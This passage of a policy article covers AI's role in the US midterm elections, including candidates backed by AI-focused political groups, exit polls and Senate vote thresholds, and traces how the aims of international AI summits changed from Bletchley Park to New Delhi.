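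The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law on discrimination. The network therefore helped elect a leading legislator on each concern. This is decent evidence that the alliance can work in politics, though the Democrats' large victory would have helped both men regardless.

What voters wanted is less clear. In exit polls, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Much of the anger was about data centres and jobs, so a member of Congress could respond by restricting data-centre construction and do nothing about deepfakes or runaway agents.

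Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, but most bills need 60 votes, and the president can veto what passes. Blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one, so backing 41 winners may be worth more to Leading the Future than it seems. None of the three speakers on the panel Keith describes was confident of a comprehensive federal law within a year.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The aims of the international AI summits have changed more than those of national laws. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. It also mentioned bias and privacy. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

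The statement from France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 was about inclusion, jobs, the environment and access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said at the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 took "People, Planet, Progress" as its theme. One of its seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, and others covered skills, science and economic development.

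Talking less about takeover doesn't guarantee that governments will do more about present harms. After Bletchley, catastrophe moved down the summit agenda, and Paris gave far more space to work and inequality. But investment and national competition also took up much of the agenda, and neither Paris nor New Delhi produced binding rules on influence operations or biased decisions.

The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the midterms, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. Governments disagree deeply about what people may say before an election, but all of them have computer networks that a runaway agent could attack, so sharing reports of such incidents may be the easiest thing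 to agree on first.
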